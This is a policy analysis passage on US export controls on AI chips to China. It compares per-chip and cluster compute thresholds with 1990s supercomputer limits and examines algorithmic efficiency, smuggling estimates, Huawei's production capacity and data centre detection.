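### One chip or a whole cluster

Ordinary products have already reached the limit for a single chip. Data centre chips first exceeded 4,800 TPP in about 2020, and by October 2023 the rules covered high-performing gaming chips, according to CSET. Silicon Graphics workstations similarly passed the 195 MTOPS threshold in 1993. If BIS keeps the limit at 4,800 TPP, the controls will eventually cover chips that millions of households own, but raising it will free stronger chips from control.

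But a household with one such chip cannot train a leading AI model, which takes thousands of chips working together. A limit on each chip also does little to stop a buyer who can afford many weaker ones. *The H20 Problem*, a warning from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes pending orders from Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios, those H20s would have the same total TPP as about 195,000 H200s.

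The rules also limit some clusters. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer, as KPMG quotes it, is based on a system's collective peak speed within a space about the size of a cube with 35-foot sides. IFP thinks Tencent very likely broke this rule by installing H20s at a site where it trained a large model. If so, Tencent could have broken the law by combining chips it had bought lawfully, and BIS would have had trouble detecting the violation from sales records.

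Even this definition is becoming outdated. Nvidia has cut 64-bit capacity so much to make room for AI work that AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit numbers. A very large cluster of new Nvidia chips could therefore stay below the 64-bit limit, although it would probably exceed the 32-bit one.

As ordinary hardware improves, a limit on single chips fails first, because one popular product above the limit is enough to defeat it. A limit on clusters fails later, when it can be reached with so few chips that nobody would notice them. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 27 servers, each with eight B300s, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. If chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, a single server will reach the limit in about 2032, just as one popular server matched the last MTOPS threshold.

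### How much computing power important uses need

The three premises of the 1995 Stanford study also provide a test for limits on AI chips. The first premise is that important uses need very fast computers. This has become harder to assess because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that these improvements reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 3 × 10^24 after two years. Nobody in the 1990s reported savings anywhere near this large for weapon calculations.

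Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

These figures make the November limit look less secure. A customer who rents 12 million TPP for a year and uses 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed on 16-bit numbers can perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of Kaplan's figure. If better algorithms cut the computation needed sixfold each year, the customer could match a model that took 10^26 operations about 15 months after its developer had trained it, without exceeding the limit. This rough calculation assumes that the customer knows the same methods as the leading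 companies and that the savings apply equally to small training runs. But it suggests that better algorithms may undermine a limit on clusters well before faster chips do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation is weaker support for controls than it appears, because newer models have generally had both more computing power and better algorithms, and it cannot alone separate their effects.

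Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Companies also need it to serve their customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of controls, but it describes the proponents' argument that the controls are meant to deny China the benefits of using AI across its whole economy. Using AI that widely would take vast numbers of chips even if a single training run took few. The paper objects that if advanced AI is a weapon, controls of this kind are unlikely to keep China from obtaining it.

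The answer therefore depends on the purpose of the limit. The first premise holds if the United States wants to stay ahead in research or to restrict how widely China can use AI, but it fails fairly soon if officials want to deny China a particular ability permanently. As with weapon calculations in the 1990s, controls remain useful only while new uses that need more computing power replace the old ones, as has happened so far in AI.

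### What China can do with the chips

The second premise, that countries of concern can use the hardware, is almost certainly true of China. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s, the chips with slower links, and made up for the slower links by dividing the work and data more cleverly. There is far less evidence that other countries of concern, such as Iran and North Korea, have the engineers and money to build a leading model.

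Military use of advanced chips is less certain than commercial use. In 2023 a member of the public told BIS that Chinese weapons mostly rely on older chips made in China. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical to the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and to the supercomputers that help design them. It also listed AI uses such as target recognition, battlefield decisions and cyber attacks. Like the lists of the 1980s, BIS's list describes what the technology could do but gives little idea of how much computing power each use requires.

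### Whether anyone can control the hardware

An individual AI chip would be close to uncontrollable by the Stanford study's tests of size, price and numbers. A smuggler can put several H20s in a suitcase. IFP valued the 1.3 million H20s at more than $16 billion, or about $12,000 each.

The evidence on smuggling supports this. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is about a million chips. The best-known diversion of the 1990s involved 17 IBM computers. The White House had not publicly accepted such claims by late November 2026. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said then that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that the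 most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But even a tenth of the SemiAnalysis figure would be a serious failure of control.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why this is possible. Export controls assume that somebody can check how a buyer uses the chips, detect diversion through other countries and prevent buyers from combining weaker chips, but the controls provide no way to do any of these things. The paper calls for mechanisms in the hardware to fill the gap, similar to the sealed recorders and restricted operating systems that engineers were developing for supercomputers in 1994.

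A large data centre is much easier to find than a chip because it occupies buildings that cannot be moved and uses as much electricity as a town. Working from outside China, the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). It put the site at about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and China could have spread its chips over many smaller ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls have had no effect.

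But the United States cannot control every data centre it can find. It has leverage over an operator in Malaysia that wants more chips, but it cannot close a site in Inner Mongolia or count on being allowed to inspect it. Being able to find large clusters therefore helps mainly in controlling the rented computing power that the November rule covers.

The small number of manufacturers is a stronger reason to expect these limits to last longer than the MTOPS limits did. Nvidia dominates the market, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its closest rivals, AMD and Intel, were catching up but not fast enough to threaten its position. All three companies are American. Controls on chipmaking machines, notably those of the Dutch company ASML, also make it harder for a Chinese manufacturer to expand. American companies dominated the market for fast computers in the 1990s too, but they sold the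 same processors in ordinary workstations worldwide.

Chinese companies can move part of their work to domestic chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider Nvidia's H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek says that a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 950, already handles substantial live traffic for one of its AI models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a leading model, so DeepSeek's experience does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for every purpose.

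Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips. An estimate that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite puts its production capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2 per cent in 2027 as Nvidia grows faster. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled foreign chip parts and memory before the controls on them took effect, so part of its output may depend on supplies it cannot replace. Chinese memory manufacturers were planning to ship a more advanced type of memory by 2026, which would ease the memory shortage.

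Under the old legal test of foreign availability, China has chips roughly comparable in quality to the H200 but not enough of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and the quality of Huawei's chips supports that. But the shortage suggests that the controls can still slow China down. Even the Global Times article accepts that tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power, and it cites a CNBC report that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

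How long the shortage lasts also depends on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes that policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and calls a middle course more likely than either. Officials have not yet lost track of AI data centres as they did of ordinary computers in the 1990s, but in January 2026 they relaxed the limit on chips for China even though the hardware had not changed.
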